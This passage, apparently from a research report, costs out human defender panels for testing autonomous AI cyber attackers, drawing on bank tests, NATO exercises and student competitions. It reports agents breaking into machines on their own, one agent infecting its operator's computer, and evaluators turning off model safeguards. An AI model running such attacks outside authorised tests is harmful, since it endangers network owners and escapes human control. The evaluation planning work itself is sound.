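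The event has serious gaps as a measurement of AI attackers. Its scores ranked the defenders, so they don't show how often an AI agent reached its goal or how much the defenders reduced its chances. The agents may also have been weak. In a September trial that Standoff's online platform ran with the training company CyberED, only 33 of 310 agents completed the full practice attack. The automated defence system MaxPatrol O2 worked alongside the human teams in October, but the organisers published no comparable score for it.

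It also matters what the defenders are allowed to do. Positive Technologies' *Five products one goal* distinguishes between a monitoring mode, in which teams detect and investigate incidents, and a response mode, in which they also block attacks. The October tasks look more like monitoring, but a panel in a live trial would need the response mode, since investigating an intruder doesn't remove them.

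Standoff teams also defend with the organiser's products. A team whose employer uses different software could spend much of an eight-hour event learning where to find the logs. An evaluator that borrows a team should either install the team's usual tools on the range or allow extra time for practice.

Regular training would make it easier to borrow analysts from their employers. In August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* that Positive Technologies was launching an online range where SOC teams practise against several AI agents that choose their own route through the network. If employers already set aside days for such practice, an evaluator could ask for one of those days rather than an extra one.

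### Buying a managed monitoring service

An evaluator who hires a managed service doesn't have to assemble a team or build a rota, because the provider's analysts already work together, know their own tools and cover nights. There is very little direct evidence about using such a service to test an AI attacker, and the prices here are only illustrative.

These services usually charge a subscription based on the number of machines or users, or on the volume of logs. Three seats staffed around the clock cost nearly $46,000 a week in the earlier calculation. If 20 customers shared them equally, each customer's share of the analysts' pay would be about $2,300 a week. The provider would have to charge more than that to cover software and profit. If the provider required a one-year contract, the evaluator's share of the analysts' pay alone would be about $119,000, no matter how few attacks the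 evaluator ran.

The provider would need some weeks to connect the range to its systems and learn which alerts to ignore. The evaluator would be buying only a share of the analysts' attention. Many contracts also leave part of the response to the customer. An analyst might spot the model, phone the customer to recommend disabling an account, and then wait for the customer to do it. The evaluator would have to supply someone to answer the phone, and the trial would partly measure how quickly that person acted.

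The provider's analysts may watch a customer more closely than usual if they know a test is coming, so the test would be more realistic if they weren't told. The provider's management should still agree beforehand, because other customers could suffer if analysts spent the night responding to a simulated emergency.

### Testing a SOC at its own desks

The best reason to test a SOC in its own environment is that its analysts rely on local knowledge, which doesn't carry over when they are borrowed to defend another network. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes analysts at a university SOC who combined formal procedures with what they knew about the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. The researchers spent about fourteen months there, observing the work and developing an AI assistant for it.

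Banks already undergo tests of this kind, called threat-led penetration testing, in which a hired red team imitates a realistic attacker against a bank's live systems. Britain's scheme is CBEST, and the European Union's is TIBER-EU, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says financial firms selected under EU law must have such a test at least every three years.

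The SOC normally doesn't know the test is happening. Blaze Infosec's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA* argues that this secrecy shows how well the organisation really detects and responds to an attack. Since 2025, TIBER-EU has also required purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders review what happened together. This gives the bank useful training in return for its analysts' time.

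Such tests are expensive and slow. SureCloud's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing* puts the cost at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests, and allows about two months for preparation alone. *RTS on TLPT*, an unsigned online guide to the EU rules, advises a budget of €150,000 to €400,000 and 9 to 12 months. Both estimates are for EU tests, and a CBEST test may cost a different amount.

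ESAs' *CP on draft RTS on TLPT* (2023), a consultation on draft rules by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, postponed a detailed cost-benefit analysis because too little information was available. The commercial estimates are therefore useful for judging the scale of the cost, but not for setting a precise budget.

These prices probably exclude the cost of the defenders, whom the bank already employs. Most of the money presumably pays for preparation, intelligence about likely attackers and the red team's work. At the median British contractor rate, £200,000 would pay a three-seat panel for 59 attacks of 15.4 hours each on an existing range. Replacing the human attackers with an AI model would save some of their wages, but the bank would still need to plan the test, obtain approval and protect its customers.

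Protecting live systems from an AI attacker also takes people. On the university network, a researcher watched each AI agent throughout and could stop it, while a member of the IT department monitored the network's logs. The IT team knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions it would normally have blocked. This arrangement made the study safer, but because the IT team let those actions through, Lin and colleagues say the test lacked authentic defensive conditions.

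A bank could keep its SOC uninformed of the test and let a small control team stop it, as the regulated tests do. The control team would have to watch closely, because a model can do damage faster than a human tester. Each intervention would also interrupt the trial and might alert the SOC to something unusual.

Repeating the test is even harder. A SOC that has just discovered one test will expect another, so 12 tests at a single bank wouldn't be independent or all come as a surprise. Using 12 banks would cost at least £2.4 million on SureCloud's figure, and their networks and analysts would differ. One success against one bank would still be worth knowing about, but it would be weak evidence of the model's usual success rate.

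A copy of the organisation's network might be a compromise. The analysts could stay at their desks and use their normal tools while the model attacked the copy, which the evaluator could reset afterwards. Lin and colleagues propose building runnable replicas of real environments so that researchers can repeat tests over longer periods. Live customers would be safe, and the analysts could still use much of their local knowledge. However, they would need time away from the real network, and the copy would need convincing everyday activity.

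## What can military cyber exercises supply, and on what terms?

Military cyber exercises already take thousands of people away from their normal work each year to defend simulated networks. An evaluator that entered its AI attacker in one of the largest exercises could test it against 16 teams in two days without paying their wages. But the organisers run these events to train people, so they would decide when the attack happens, when it has to stop and who sees the results.

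### How Locked Shields works

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, has organised Locked Shields annually since 2010. According to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), more than 4,000 people from 41 nations take part, with 16 defending teams. Each team plays a rapid reaction force helping a fictional ally, Berylia, and defends simulated national infrastructure that includes power grids, 5G networks and satellite systems. The organisers added an election system in 2026.

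The organisers planned about 8,000 attacks over two days. If that is the total for all teams, each team faced about 500, or roughly one every two minutes over two eight-hour days. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the model was the only intruder.

*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) describes how the attacks and scoring worked in 2024. A human red team attacked by hand while automated tools launched further attacks, and event logs helped show whether an automated attack had succeeded. Software regularly checked that services were running and deducted points if they weren't. People playing ordinary users rated how well the defending team helped them. Defending teams also earned points for situation reports, forensic work, legal reports and public communication.

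This scoring could change how a team fights an AI intruder. A team loses points when it resets a compromised machine to its original state, so it may try to clean the machine by hand and miss a hidden way back in. It may also tolerate a suspicious login for a while rather than shut down a service that earns points. Real companies face similar trade-offs, but the organisers' point values may not match what a company would lose.

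Teams mostly take part from their own countries. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) says the Romanian participants worked from a university library in Bucharest. They had from 13 to 21 April to learn the network before the live exercise on 22 and 23 April. Spain's Defence Staff (2026) also describes a week of preparation before two live days.

The organisers hold a final rehearsal, called the Partners' Run, four weeks before the live days. University of Tartu (2026) dates the rehearsal to 25 and 26 March. An AI attacker would have to be ready by then to take part, and the organisers would probably want to start planning for the attacker months earlier.

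The United States has smaller exercises of its own. US Cyber Command runs Cyber Flag for military cyber teams, often with allies. The National Guard runs Cyber Shield, whose participants are mostly part-time soldiers and airmen, many with civilian jobs in IT. Both have usually drawn hundreds of people. NATO also runs Cyber Coalition, which had more than 1,800 participants in 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

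### What a team costs, and what an evaluator would pay

Attendance figures allow a rough estimate of what governments and employers spend on the defenders at Locked Shields. Dividing 4,000 people by 16 teams gives 250 per team. For an eight-hour day at $91 an hour, the calculation is:

250 people × 8 hours × $91 = $182,000 per team per day

The $91 rate for American civilian analysts is only a stand-in for military pay, although *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that participants generally come from government and the private sector as well as the military. Many of the 41 nations pay less than the United States, so the low rate of $53, which gives $106,000, may be more accurate.

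Preparation makes each live day more expensive. Only two of the nine working days between 13 and 23 April were live. If the whole team attended all nine, each live day would cost four and a half days of everyone's pay, or $819,000 at the middle rate. That is probably too high, because some people must have joined late or prepared part-time.

Attendance dates for a smaller group give a better-grounded figure. *Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26* (Virtue, 2026) reports that twelve members of the Maryland Air National Guard took part from 11 to 25 April. That period contains ten working days, so the group's time would cost $87,360 at $91 an hour, or $43,680 for each of the two live days. Flights and accommodation would be extra.

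| Defenders | Paid person-days per live day | Cost at $53 an hour | Cost at $91 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three analysts, no preparation | 3 | $1,272 | $2,184 |
| Twelve Maryland airmen, with preparation | 60 | $25,440 | $43,680 |
| Team of 250, live day only | 250 | $106,000 | $182,000 |
| Team of 250, with preparation | 1,125 | $477,000 | $819,000 |

These costs are estimates and exclude the cyber range, the attackers and the organisers. If a quarter of the 4,000 people were attackers or organisers, the cost of each team would fall by a quarter. If everyone were included and attended all nine days, the total would be about $26 million at the middle rate.

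An AI evaluator doesn't need most of what that money buys. A team of 250 includes lawyers, press officers and specialists in systems the model might never touch. Larger teams don't necessarily perform better, either. Sarjakivi and Moilanen's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* found that the high-performing teams at Locked Shields 2025 had 23% fewer people than the average team.

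The evaluator could pay very little, since the defenders' employers pay them whether or not an AI attacker takes part. Sending two engineers for ten working days at $91 an hour would cost $14,560. If GPT-6.2 Astra attacked all 16 teams for 16 hours each at about $11 an hour, the tokens would add about $2,800, bringing the total to roughly $17,400, or $1,100 per team. Sixteen separate trials at the $8,630 estimated earlier would cost about $138,000.

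The organisers may want an evaluator to lend engineers, give the teams free access to a model or pay a fee in return. CCDCOE says more than 100 industry partners contributed to the 2026 exercise, and official sponsors such as Siemens and Bitdefender also provided expertise and technology. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS (2026), says it hosted more than half of the virtual machines and sent specialists to help.

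### Where AI has already taken part

Crossed Swords, a smaller CCDCOE exercise, is the clearest case of AI on the attacking side. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that the 2026 event ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the exercise added AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak to its offensive training. Daybreak gives vetted security teams access to advanced AI for authorised work (OpenAI, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*).

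Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, says NATO operators built and deployed the agents with OpenAI's help. Suciu (2026), in *The National Interest*, adds that people kept control of the AI. The participants included threat hunters and digital forensics specialists as well as attackers.

It isn't clear whether any of these defenders faced the agents. The threat hunters might have been looking for AI intruders, using AI themselves or working on a separate task. The 2025 exercise had a similar mix of people, according to its directors, Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*. Splunk's *Crossed Swords 2025* describes a "yellow team" at that exercise that collected logs from the machines and the network, looked for traces of the attackers and taught them how to leave fewer. The team displayed the attackers' mistakes on a "Wall of OPSEC Failures"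 (OPSEC, or operational security, here means staying hidden) and briefed them every afternoon.

A yellow team whose job is to coach the attackers doesn't evict them, so it does only part of a defender panel's work. But it could help measure how much noise a model makes, a question that Zero Energy left open. An evaluator could record how long the yellow team took to notice each AI agent and compare that with how long it took to notice human attackers on the same network. The team would have to withhold its feedback from the model until the end, or the later results would partly measure its coaching. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, says its tools caught many of the attacks but missed some.

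AI's role at Crossed Swords has grown quickly. Dall and Hladky describe the 2025 experiment as a planning exercise in which trainees worked first without AI and then with openly available models on a small server. A year later, participants were deploying agents in cyber operations.

Most documented experiments at Locked Shields are on the defending side. Pihelgas belongs to a joint research team from CCDCOE and Swiss and Dutch defence institutions that has used the exercise to explore AI defence agents, including for sorting alerts, adding context to them and deciding which incidents are most urgent (Pihelgas, 2026). In one experiment, agents on several machines each found the same vulnerability at a slightly different time, and Pihelgas thinks they would have found it much faster if they had shared information. The research team took part in the March 2026 rehearsal, where 16 teams faced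 about 6,000 attacks, but Pihelgas describes what the agents can do and does not report their scores.

In 2022, Argonne National Laboratory, an American research centre, led a test of an AI defence agent at Cyber Coalition. All the teams kept their simulated power grids running, so that result gives little indication of how much the agent helped. Tammsoo found that at least one Locked Shields team used AI to answer support requests in 2024.

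Rozouvan reports that by 2026 a CCDCOE representative was calling language models "a massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence. An evaluator should therefore expect teams from these exercises to use AI. The evaluator could ask some teams to work without it, but those teams would miss the chance to practise with tools they may use in a real incident.

Some military AI exercises don't involve a network. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise that brought 14 senior industry executives to the Pentagon. Such exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, can improve plans for a cyberattack but can't show whether anyone would catch an AI intruder.

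### The organisers' terms

Military cyber exercises are primarily for training. The official objectives that Tammsoo lists include teaching teams to detect and limit large attacks, training non-technical staff and building trust between countries. They also include learning which defensive methods work best, so the organisers have some interest in evidence.

Training the defenders and evaluating the AI attacker would conflict if the attacker were very strong or very weak. A model that took over a team's whole network in the first hour would leave 250 people with little to practise on. The organisers would probably stop it or restore the systems, even though the evaluator would want to see what happened next. If the model were weak, someone on the red team might help it past an obstacle to keep the defenders busy, and the evaluator could no longer attribute its success to the model alone.

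The conditions also change from year to year. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) says the organisers add new technologies and challenges each year, and that in 2025 they moved to cloud-based infrastructure and redesigned the scoring. There were 18 teams in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. If one model did better in 2027 than another did in 2026, the evaluator wouldn't know whether the model, the network or the defenders made the difference. Repeating the test would mean waiting another year, and the organisers fix the dates long before anyone knows which models will be ready.

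Useful data is also hard to get, even for researchers with good connections. Tammsoo hoped to study all 18 teams from 2024 but got only four, and interviewed their members about nine months after the exercise. CCDCOE's 2025 survey had a very low response rate. Sarjakivi and Moilanen couldn't get the teams' operations plans and had to extract the main decisions from reports written afterwards. An evaluator would need much more detail, including logs of what the defenders saw and when they acted. The evaluator should agree in writing beforehand which records it can keep and what it can publish, since few countries will want to publicize how an AI beat their team.

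Secrecy rules differ between exercises. Tines (2026), a software company, says the British exercise Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 ran in a classified environment with no connection to outside networks. Tines had to install more than 40 copies of its software directly on the range. A model that runs only on its developer's servers couldn't take part in such an exercise unless the developer installed a copy on the range. An open-weight model would be much easier to bring in, but it might not be the model the evaluator most wants to test.

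Locked Shields seems less closed, since so much of it runs on a commercial cloud. But an AI developer might not want people from 41 nations to study the methods of an unreleased model, and its government might object too. The evaluator would probably also want to disable the model's cyber safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy, and that would make approval harder. Cyber Shield could be a better choice for an American evaluator because it is unclassified and most of its participants are American.

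### Sixteen teams with the same task

Despite these terms, a large exercise offers many fresh teams defending at the same time, which would be very hard to arrange privately. Locked Shields has 16, whereas one panel would need about 31 eight-hour days to face 16 attacks of 15.4 hours each. Similarly, Sarjakivi and Moilanen chose the exercise because all 17 teams in 2025 received the same scenario, rules and orders.

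Having many teams helps the evaluator separate the model's skill from the defenders'. If a model beats one panel, the panel may have been poor, but that explanation is much less likely if the model beats 14 teams out of 16. If it beats eight, the evaluator can look for what the other eight did differently. The evaluator could also test one model against half of the teams and another model against the rest, which would avoid the problem of comparing different years.

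The exercise's organisers already use automated tools alongside the human red team, and an AI agent could replace one of those tools. They would have to reserve some machines for the agent, because otherwise it might use access that a human attacker had already gained. Two eight-hour days with a pause overnight would be just long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but far too short for GPT-6 Astra's.

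Some of these teams combine people from different countries or organizations. NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) describes a team of people from NATO and two countries. Romania shared a team with Ukraine and Moldova, and the Maryland airmen joined teams from Virginia, Finland and Estonia. After a week of preparation, such a group should work together better than newly hired contractors, but probably not as well as an established SOC.

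The Partners' Run may be a more realistic place to start than the main exercise. It also has 16 teams, from universities, industry and defence organisations, and researchers already use it for AI experiments. If an AI attacker broke something there, the organisers would have four weeks to fix it before the main event.

An evaluator could also ask to join a small training week. Connell (2026) reports that soldiers from the Maryland Army National Guard's 169th Cyber Protection Team and another American unit practised defending critical infrastructure at Tallinn's CR14 cyber range from 17 to 21 May. Such a week offers far fewer defenders, but some of them already serve in the same unit. The model could be the only attacker, and the range staff could reset the network for another attempt the next day.

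## How far can student teams and volunteers fill the seats?

Student competitions pit far more teams against live attackers than military exercises do, and the players are unpaid. In 2025, the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) drew 202 college teams with 1,820 members, according to NCCDC, which runs the competition's national final. The military exercise Locked Shields has 16 teams. In spring 2026, CCDC's attackers used AI agents against some of the students. But people steered those agents, so the events don't show how students would do against a model working alone.

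### How the student season works

Each team takes over the network of a fictional company and must keep it running while attackers break in. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) allow eight players from a roster of 12, with at most two graduate students among them. Players must be full-time students, except in their final semester, and can compete for at most five seasons. They earn points for keeping services such as email running and for completing business tasks. They lose points for successful attacks, but a thorough incident report can reduce the penalty.

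Teams compete in qualifying rounds in winter and regional finals in March. The Rocky Mountain regional, which Regis University hosts, started with 15 teams in January and had eight left to face up to 20 professional attackers in March (Regis University, 2026). The nine regional winners and one runner-up that wins a wild-card round go to the national final in late April.

By then the teams are well rehearsed. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes months of training and many mock competitions. Two alternates attended every practice, and each player had a list of things to do as soon as they got to the keyboard. Contractors who meet on the morning of a trial have had no such preparation together, although they have probably handled more real incidents.

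The students also do a different job from SOC analysts. They administer the network as well as defend it, and they know that professionals are attacking from the first minute, whereas an analyst on an ordinary night shift first has to work out whether there is an intruder.

The scoring also draws students' attention away from the intruder. According to NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), business tasks and working services each made up half of the available points at the Northeast regional, and attackers could take away no more than half of the total. A team might sensibly finish a report for its fictional boss before investigating a suspicious login. An evaluator should therefore record what the attacker reached and when, because a team's final place reflects office work as well as defence.

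### Who pays, and what the donated time is worth

The clearest running cost comes from a separate set of student events at Iowa State University. *Cyber Defense Challenge (CDC)* (2025), from the university's Center for Cybersecurity Innovation & Outreach, puts the cost of four yearly events at about $60,000, or $15,000 each on average. Two of the events are for Iowa State's own students, and each usually attracts close to 100 people, who defend for eight hours on a Saturday. At the average event cost, that is roughly 800 seat-hours at $19 each, compared with $91 for a median American analyst.

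The $19 is a rough estimate because the four events differ in size. It also leaves out the attackers, who are security practitioners from companies across the Midwest. If 100 students formed 12 teams of eight, an evaluator could in principle run 12 eight-hour trials for the price of the event plus tokens. But Iowa State's students spend several weeks building their own networks beforehand, so a difference between two trials might come from the networks rather than the defence.

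CCDC also depends on donated work. According to Cyber Florida's *Southeast Regional Event*, volunteers administer the national and regional events. The Southwest regional (SWCCDC) asks volunteers to build the network, write business tasks, play customers and attack the teams. Sponsors pay for equipment, lodging and meals.

One way to price this labour is to use the standard American value of a volunteer hour, which Associations Now's *Volunteer Time Increasing in Value* (2026) gives as $36.14. That figure is based on average hourly earnings, so it is too low for security specialists. The table prices the national final at both that rate and the $91 analyst rate. The head counts and the 16 hours of play come from published accounts. The practice time is assumed to be five hours a week for 12 weeks for each of ten people per team.

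| Donated time at the 2026 national final | Hours | At $36.14 | At $91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 student defenders, 16 hours each | 1,280 | $46,259 | $116,480 |
| About 30 attackers, 16 hours each | 480 | $17,347 | $43,680 |
| Practice by 100 students, 60 hours each (assumed) | 6,000 | $216,840 | $546,000 |

Organisers and judges would add to these totals. If the practice assumption is roughly right, most of the value lies in training before the event, and an evaluator who joined the competition would get that training for free.

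Joining a competition might require a sponsorship fee. NCCDC advertised packages from $4,000 to $40,000 for the 2026 national final. For the western regional, NCCDC's *Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition 2025 Sponsor Opportunities* lists packages from $5,000 to $20,000. Several regionals include places on the red team among their sponsor benefits, and the Southwest regional also offers access to scoring data. A $20,000 package spread over eight student teams comes to $2,500 per team. It is unclear whether the organisers would let a sponsor fill its red team place with an autonomous AI.

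The final has been used as a test site before. The University of Texas at San Antonio's *Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Effort* (2018) reports on a federal grant that helped regional hosts pay for equipment, rooms and time off from teaching. From 2013, the organisers also used the final to try out security products funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2014 they asked the ten teams to set up a complicated identity-card system, and only one team completed every step, which suggests that students under attack have little time for a researcher's extra tasks.

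Hiring students directly offers limited savings. An eight-person team paid $36.14 an hour would cost $4,452 for a 15.4-hour attack, slightly more than three analysts at $91 an hour. Three paid students would cost $1,670. Including briefing, using three students would cut the cost of the hypothetical trial priced earlier from $8,630 to about $5,440. With unpaid defenders, the trial would still cost about $3,330, because someone has to referee it, run the range and reset it.

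### The western regional, March 2026

The western regional took place on 27 and 28 March, with eight student teams and a ninth team made up only of AI agents. The main account is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), written by one of the attackers, a locksmith in their first year of red teaming. It describes using Swarnam, a tool that coordinates several Claude agents for attacks. Qweary had built Swarnam about three weeks earlier, so the account is a report on the writer's own tool.

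Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude tokens. Qweary argued that the attackers needed similar help, and Anthropic paid for some of their tokens too. About 30 attackers took part over the two days. Eight were student volunteers, four working with Swarnam and four without it.

Qweary calls the difference in output "immense", but gives no scores for the two groups of four. The only figures are for Qweary's own results, with more than 30 successful attacks reported on the first day, compared with five to ten per event before. The increase can't be attributed to the tool alone, because the network was different and Qweary had more experience by then.

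Problems during the event also undermined the comparison between the student attackers. The connection to the sponsored tokens was unreliable on the first day, and at one point an agent refused every attack task until Qweary restarted it. Some students went back to simpler methods or used their personal accounts. Qweary also walked among the students giving advice and passed stolen access to teammates, which could have raised scores in either group.

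Swarnam's users chose which team and machine to attack, described what they wanted and decided how much freedom to give the agents. Sometimes the agents found a route through several machines by themselves. This is evidence that AI can help attackers against live student defenders, but we can't calculate a success rate for the AI from it, because experienced people were attacking the same networks at the same time and often handed over access they had already gained.

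The all-AI team finished fifth of nine. It kept fewer services running than most student teams, and it didn't have to defend the cameras, printers and industrial control panel that the students had to defend. Stanford Applied Cyber lists Stanford as the winner.

### The national final, April 2026

At the national final on 24 and 25 April, attackers again used AI against students, this time ten teams of eight. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, follows seven of the attackers in a Las Vegas hotel suite. One attacker, Dan Borges, had agents install malicious software on dozens of machines while he planned the next stage of the attack. One agent began installing it on Borges's own computer instead.

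While David Cowen was out buying lunch, one of Cowen's agents noticed new software on a defending team's machine, found its default password, broke in and shared the password with other agents. This was the most independent attack in the report, but it probably didn't involve students, because Cowen and Evan Anderson were assigned to attack an eleventh team, which Anthropic had staffed with up to 32 AI agents. They also controlled their own agents closely and watched for serious mistakes.

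That all-AI team came seventh of 11, presumably unofficially, since CCDC's rules leave exhibition teams out of the rankings. Dakota State University won, and WWU (2026) reports that the University of Virginia came second and Western Washington University third.

*Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) gives a second view of the students' skill, from someone who attacked one of the teams. Qweary's group of four gained control of that team's main administrator accounts within 15 minutes. The students then built firewalls that frustrated experienced attackers, and restored essential services after several attacks. They were also the first to find malicious software that the attackers had planted on every team's network. When the attackers activated it, almost every service at every other team went down.

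Those students finished sixth of the ten student teams. UT San Antonio reports the same place for its own team, so the two accounts probably describe the same defenders. UT San Antonio's captain said the team was well protected in some places and thinly in others, and had to rebuild its identity systems from scratch while business requests kept arriving. Both accounts describe a team that recovered well but couldn't keep the attackers out.

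Safeguards limited the attackers' AI. Agents repeatedly refused to attack a simulated water treatment plant, and Anthropic's systems flagged Qweary's account on the first night. AISI had switched off the equivalent safeguards for its Zero Energy runs. The student events therefore provide little evidence of what the same models could have done without safeguards, or of what stronger models released since could do.

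### What a controlled test would have needed

To turn the western regional's two groups of student attackers into an experiment, the organisers would have had to assign the tool at random, keep the groups from sharing access, and have someone other than the tool's author count the results. Even then, eight people would be a very small sample. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so all four tool users would outscore the other four by luck one time in 70. If one person without the tool had beaten two of the tool users, luck would produce a result at least that lopsided about 6% of the time.

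That experiment would still have measured how much AI helps a human attacker. To measure the AI itself, an evaluator would have to give a model one objective and let it work without human help, on machines that no other attacker could access. Each team would need the same network and warning, and each attack would need the same token budget. Judges would record when the model reached its goal and when the defenders found and removed it.

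At the national final, the organisers could let a model attack five teams, chosen at random, while people attacked the other five. The format almost allows this already, because each student team has its own small group of attackers and groups rarely cross over. But the students facing the model might have an easier or harder contest than their rivals, and jobs and trophies depend on the result. It would be fairer to use the model in a practice round or on an extra day after the awards.

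### Players, public employees and cyber reserves

Adults who enjoy security contests are another large pool. Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking, ran a contest in 2026 in which AI agents held 93 accounts, or 2.7% of the total, which implies about 3,400 accounts altogether. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. The strongest volunteers are therefore the most likely to use AI, so an evaluator who wants a purely human panel has to ban it and check that volunteers comply.

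Most online contests test attack skills through puzzles. Someone who can break into a server knows what an intruder might do next, which is useful on a panel, but may never have had to pick one bad login out of thousands of harmless ones. At a Hack The Box event in November 2025, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Those scores measure puzzle solving, and the winners might still be mediocre at monitoring a network for intruders.

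Public employees also enter contests voluntarily. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA unveils President’s Cup Cybersecurity Competition winners* (2026) reports that more than 800 individuals and 200 teams entered a competition for US federal staff that ran from January to the end of May. Their employer already knows who they are, which is an advantage for a sensitive test. The evaluator would still need the employer's permission, as with analysts borrowed from a company.

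Some governments keep civilian volunteers ready for real attacks. Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps and the Ohio Cyber Reserve exist to help public bodies in their states, and Estonia's volunteer Defence League has a cyber unit. Many members do security work in their day jobs, so they could form stronger panels than students, and a trial against an AI attacker could also serve as training. But an emergency might force a corps to withdraw its people mid-trial, and members' employers have already agreed to release them for some real incidents.

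Military reservists bring the same advantages and divided duties. DVIDS's *Guard members assist with Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition* describes Washington Army National Guard soldiers volunteering at the competition's Pacific Rim regional, one of them as a judge. An evaluator short of referees could start by recruiting reservists as judges, since judging takes less preparation than defending an unfamiliar network.

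### Who signs up, and who stays

An open call can bring in people of almost any skill level. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, and the results give a rough idea of how much the fields varied, though the challenges differed too. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF, a contest aimed at high school students, and 30th of 161 in a Hack The Box event. It came 39th of about 180 in an invitation-only contest for technology companies, and solved nothing in two of the hardest public contests, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier.

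The other two entries were defensive. Claude came 10th of 28 in the western CCDC qualifier, where the attackers went easier on it than on the students, and sixth of nine in the regional. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) says Claude worked with very little human help.

Dropping out is a serious problem with open registration. Only 6,533 of the 10,460 picoCTF teams solved at least one challenge, so almost 38% registered and solved none. If each volunteer for a defender panel had the same 62% chance of contributing, all three members of a panel would contribute only about a quarter of the time. Spares would help, since inviting seven people for three seats would raise the chance of having at least three contributors to about 93%. This calculation treats people as if they were picoCTF teams, and volunteers who had talked to an organiser would surely be more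 reliable.

CCDC avoids much of this because each team has a college coach and a roster of 12 for eight seats. Players have trained together for months and would let their friends down by leaving. The rules also forbid substitutions once an event begins, except in extreme circumstances.

Prizes can attract volunteers cheaply. UCSB (2026) gave $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the top high school teams in a hacking contest, with money from Anthropic. If ten teams of eight competed for the same $6,000 over 16 hours, players would earn less than $5 an hour on average, and most would earn nothing. People who accept those terms probably care more about the challenge or their careers than about the money. In NCCDC's survey of its 2024 competitors, 31% said the competition had helped them get an internship or a job.

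A prize can also distort the defence. If it goes to the team that removes the AI fastest, players may shut down large parts of the company to win. Paying everyone the same amount for staying to the end would be less exciting but produce better data.

### Vetting and consent

Competition organisers check that players are students, but this doesn't establish whether someone should see an unreleased AI model attack a network. Confidentiality is an even bigger obstacle. Under NCCDC's rules, officials may log and release all activity on the competition network. The University of Texas at San Antonio reports that organisers recorded between 1 and 1.5 terabytes of traffic at a typical final and gave researchers and students free access to it. Recordings like these would be excellent evidence of how an AI attacker behaved, but its developer would have good reason to object to publishing them.

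Players' privacy needs protection too. At the western regional, Anthropic logged the sponsored Claude accounts on both sides to see how people used them. One attacker also stole the students' access tokens and read every conversation their teams had held with Claude, including questions about billing. Students join a hacking contest expecting attacks on the fictional company, and may not realize that a stranger could read their requests for help.

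The release form players sign at check-in may cover filming and network logs but not an experiment. An evaluator should tell players beforehand that an AI will attack them, what data it will collect and who will see it. It should also let them refuse without losing their place in the competition. That is hard to guarantee when the sponsor running the test is also a possible employer.

### Would students measure the wrong defender?

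The main objection to filling a cheap panel with students is that governments want to know whether an AI could get past professionals. Research on programmers suggests that being a professional matters less than experience, at least for some tasks. In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, Acar, Stransky and colleagues (2017) gave 307 GitHub users the same security-related programming tasks. Participants' years of experience affected how well and how securely their code worked, but whether they were students or professional developers made no statistically significant difference.

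*On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (Naiakshina et al., 2020), a later experiment, was less favourable to students. It compared how computer science students, freelancers and developers at German companies stored passwords. The company developers did better than the other two groups, so the students' results were a poor guide to how well professionals would do. They were still a fairly good guide to what would improve professionals' work, because explicitly telling people to store the passwords securely helped in every group.

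If defence works the same way, students could help show which of two AI models is harder to stop, even though professionals would stop both more often. But both studies involved people writing code alone, with no opponent, so the findings may not apply to a team chasing an intruder. The comparison could also fail because one model might beat students by making a lot of noise that they don't know how to interpret, while professionals would catch it at once.

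Student trials can still put a useful limit on how well an AI would do against professionals. Suppose professionals are at least as good as students when both have the same number of people, tools, warning and authority to act. Then the AI's success rate against professionals can't be higher than its rate against students. If the AI failed against all ten student teams, and the teams were a fair sample, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be:

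1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

With 16 teams and no successes, the limit would fall to about 17%. An evaluator could reasonably leave such a model out of a more expensive professional trial, provided it was sure it had set the model up properly.

The evaluator learns much less from a win. If the AI beat all ten teams, its success rate against students would almost certainly be above 74%, but its rate against professionals could be as low as zero. A win on a CCDC network would be even harder to interpret, because Qweary's group had control of its opponents' main accounts within minutes, and a loss that early may reflect the network the students inherited more than how they defended it.

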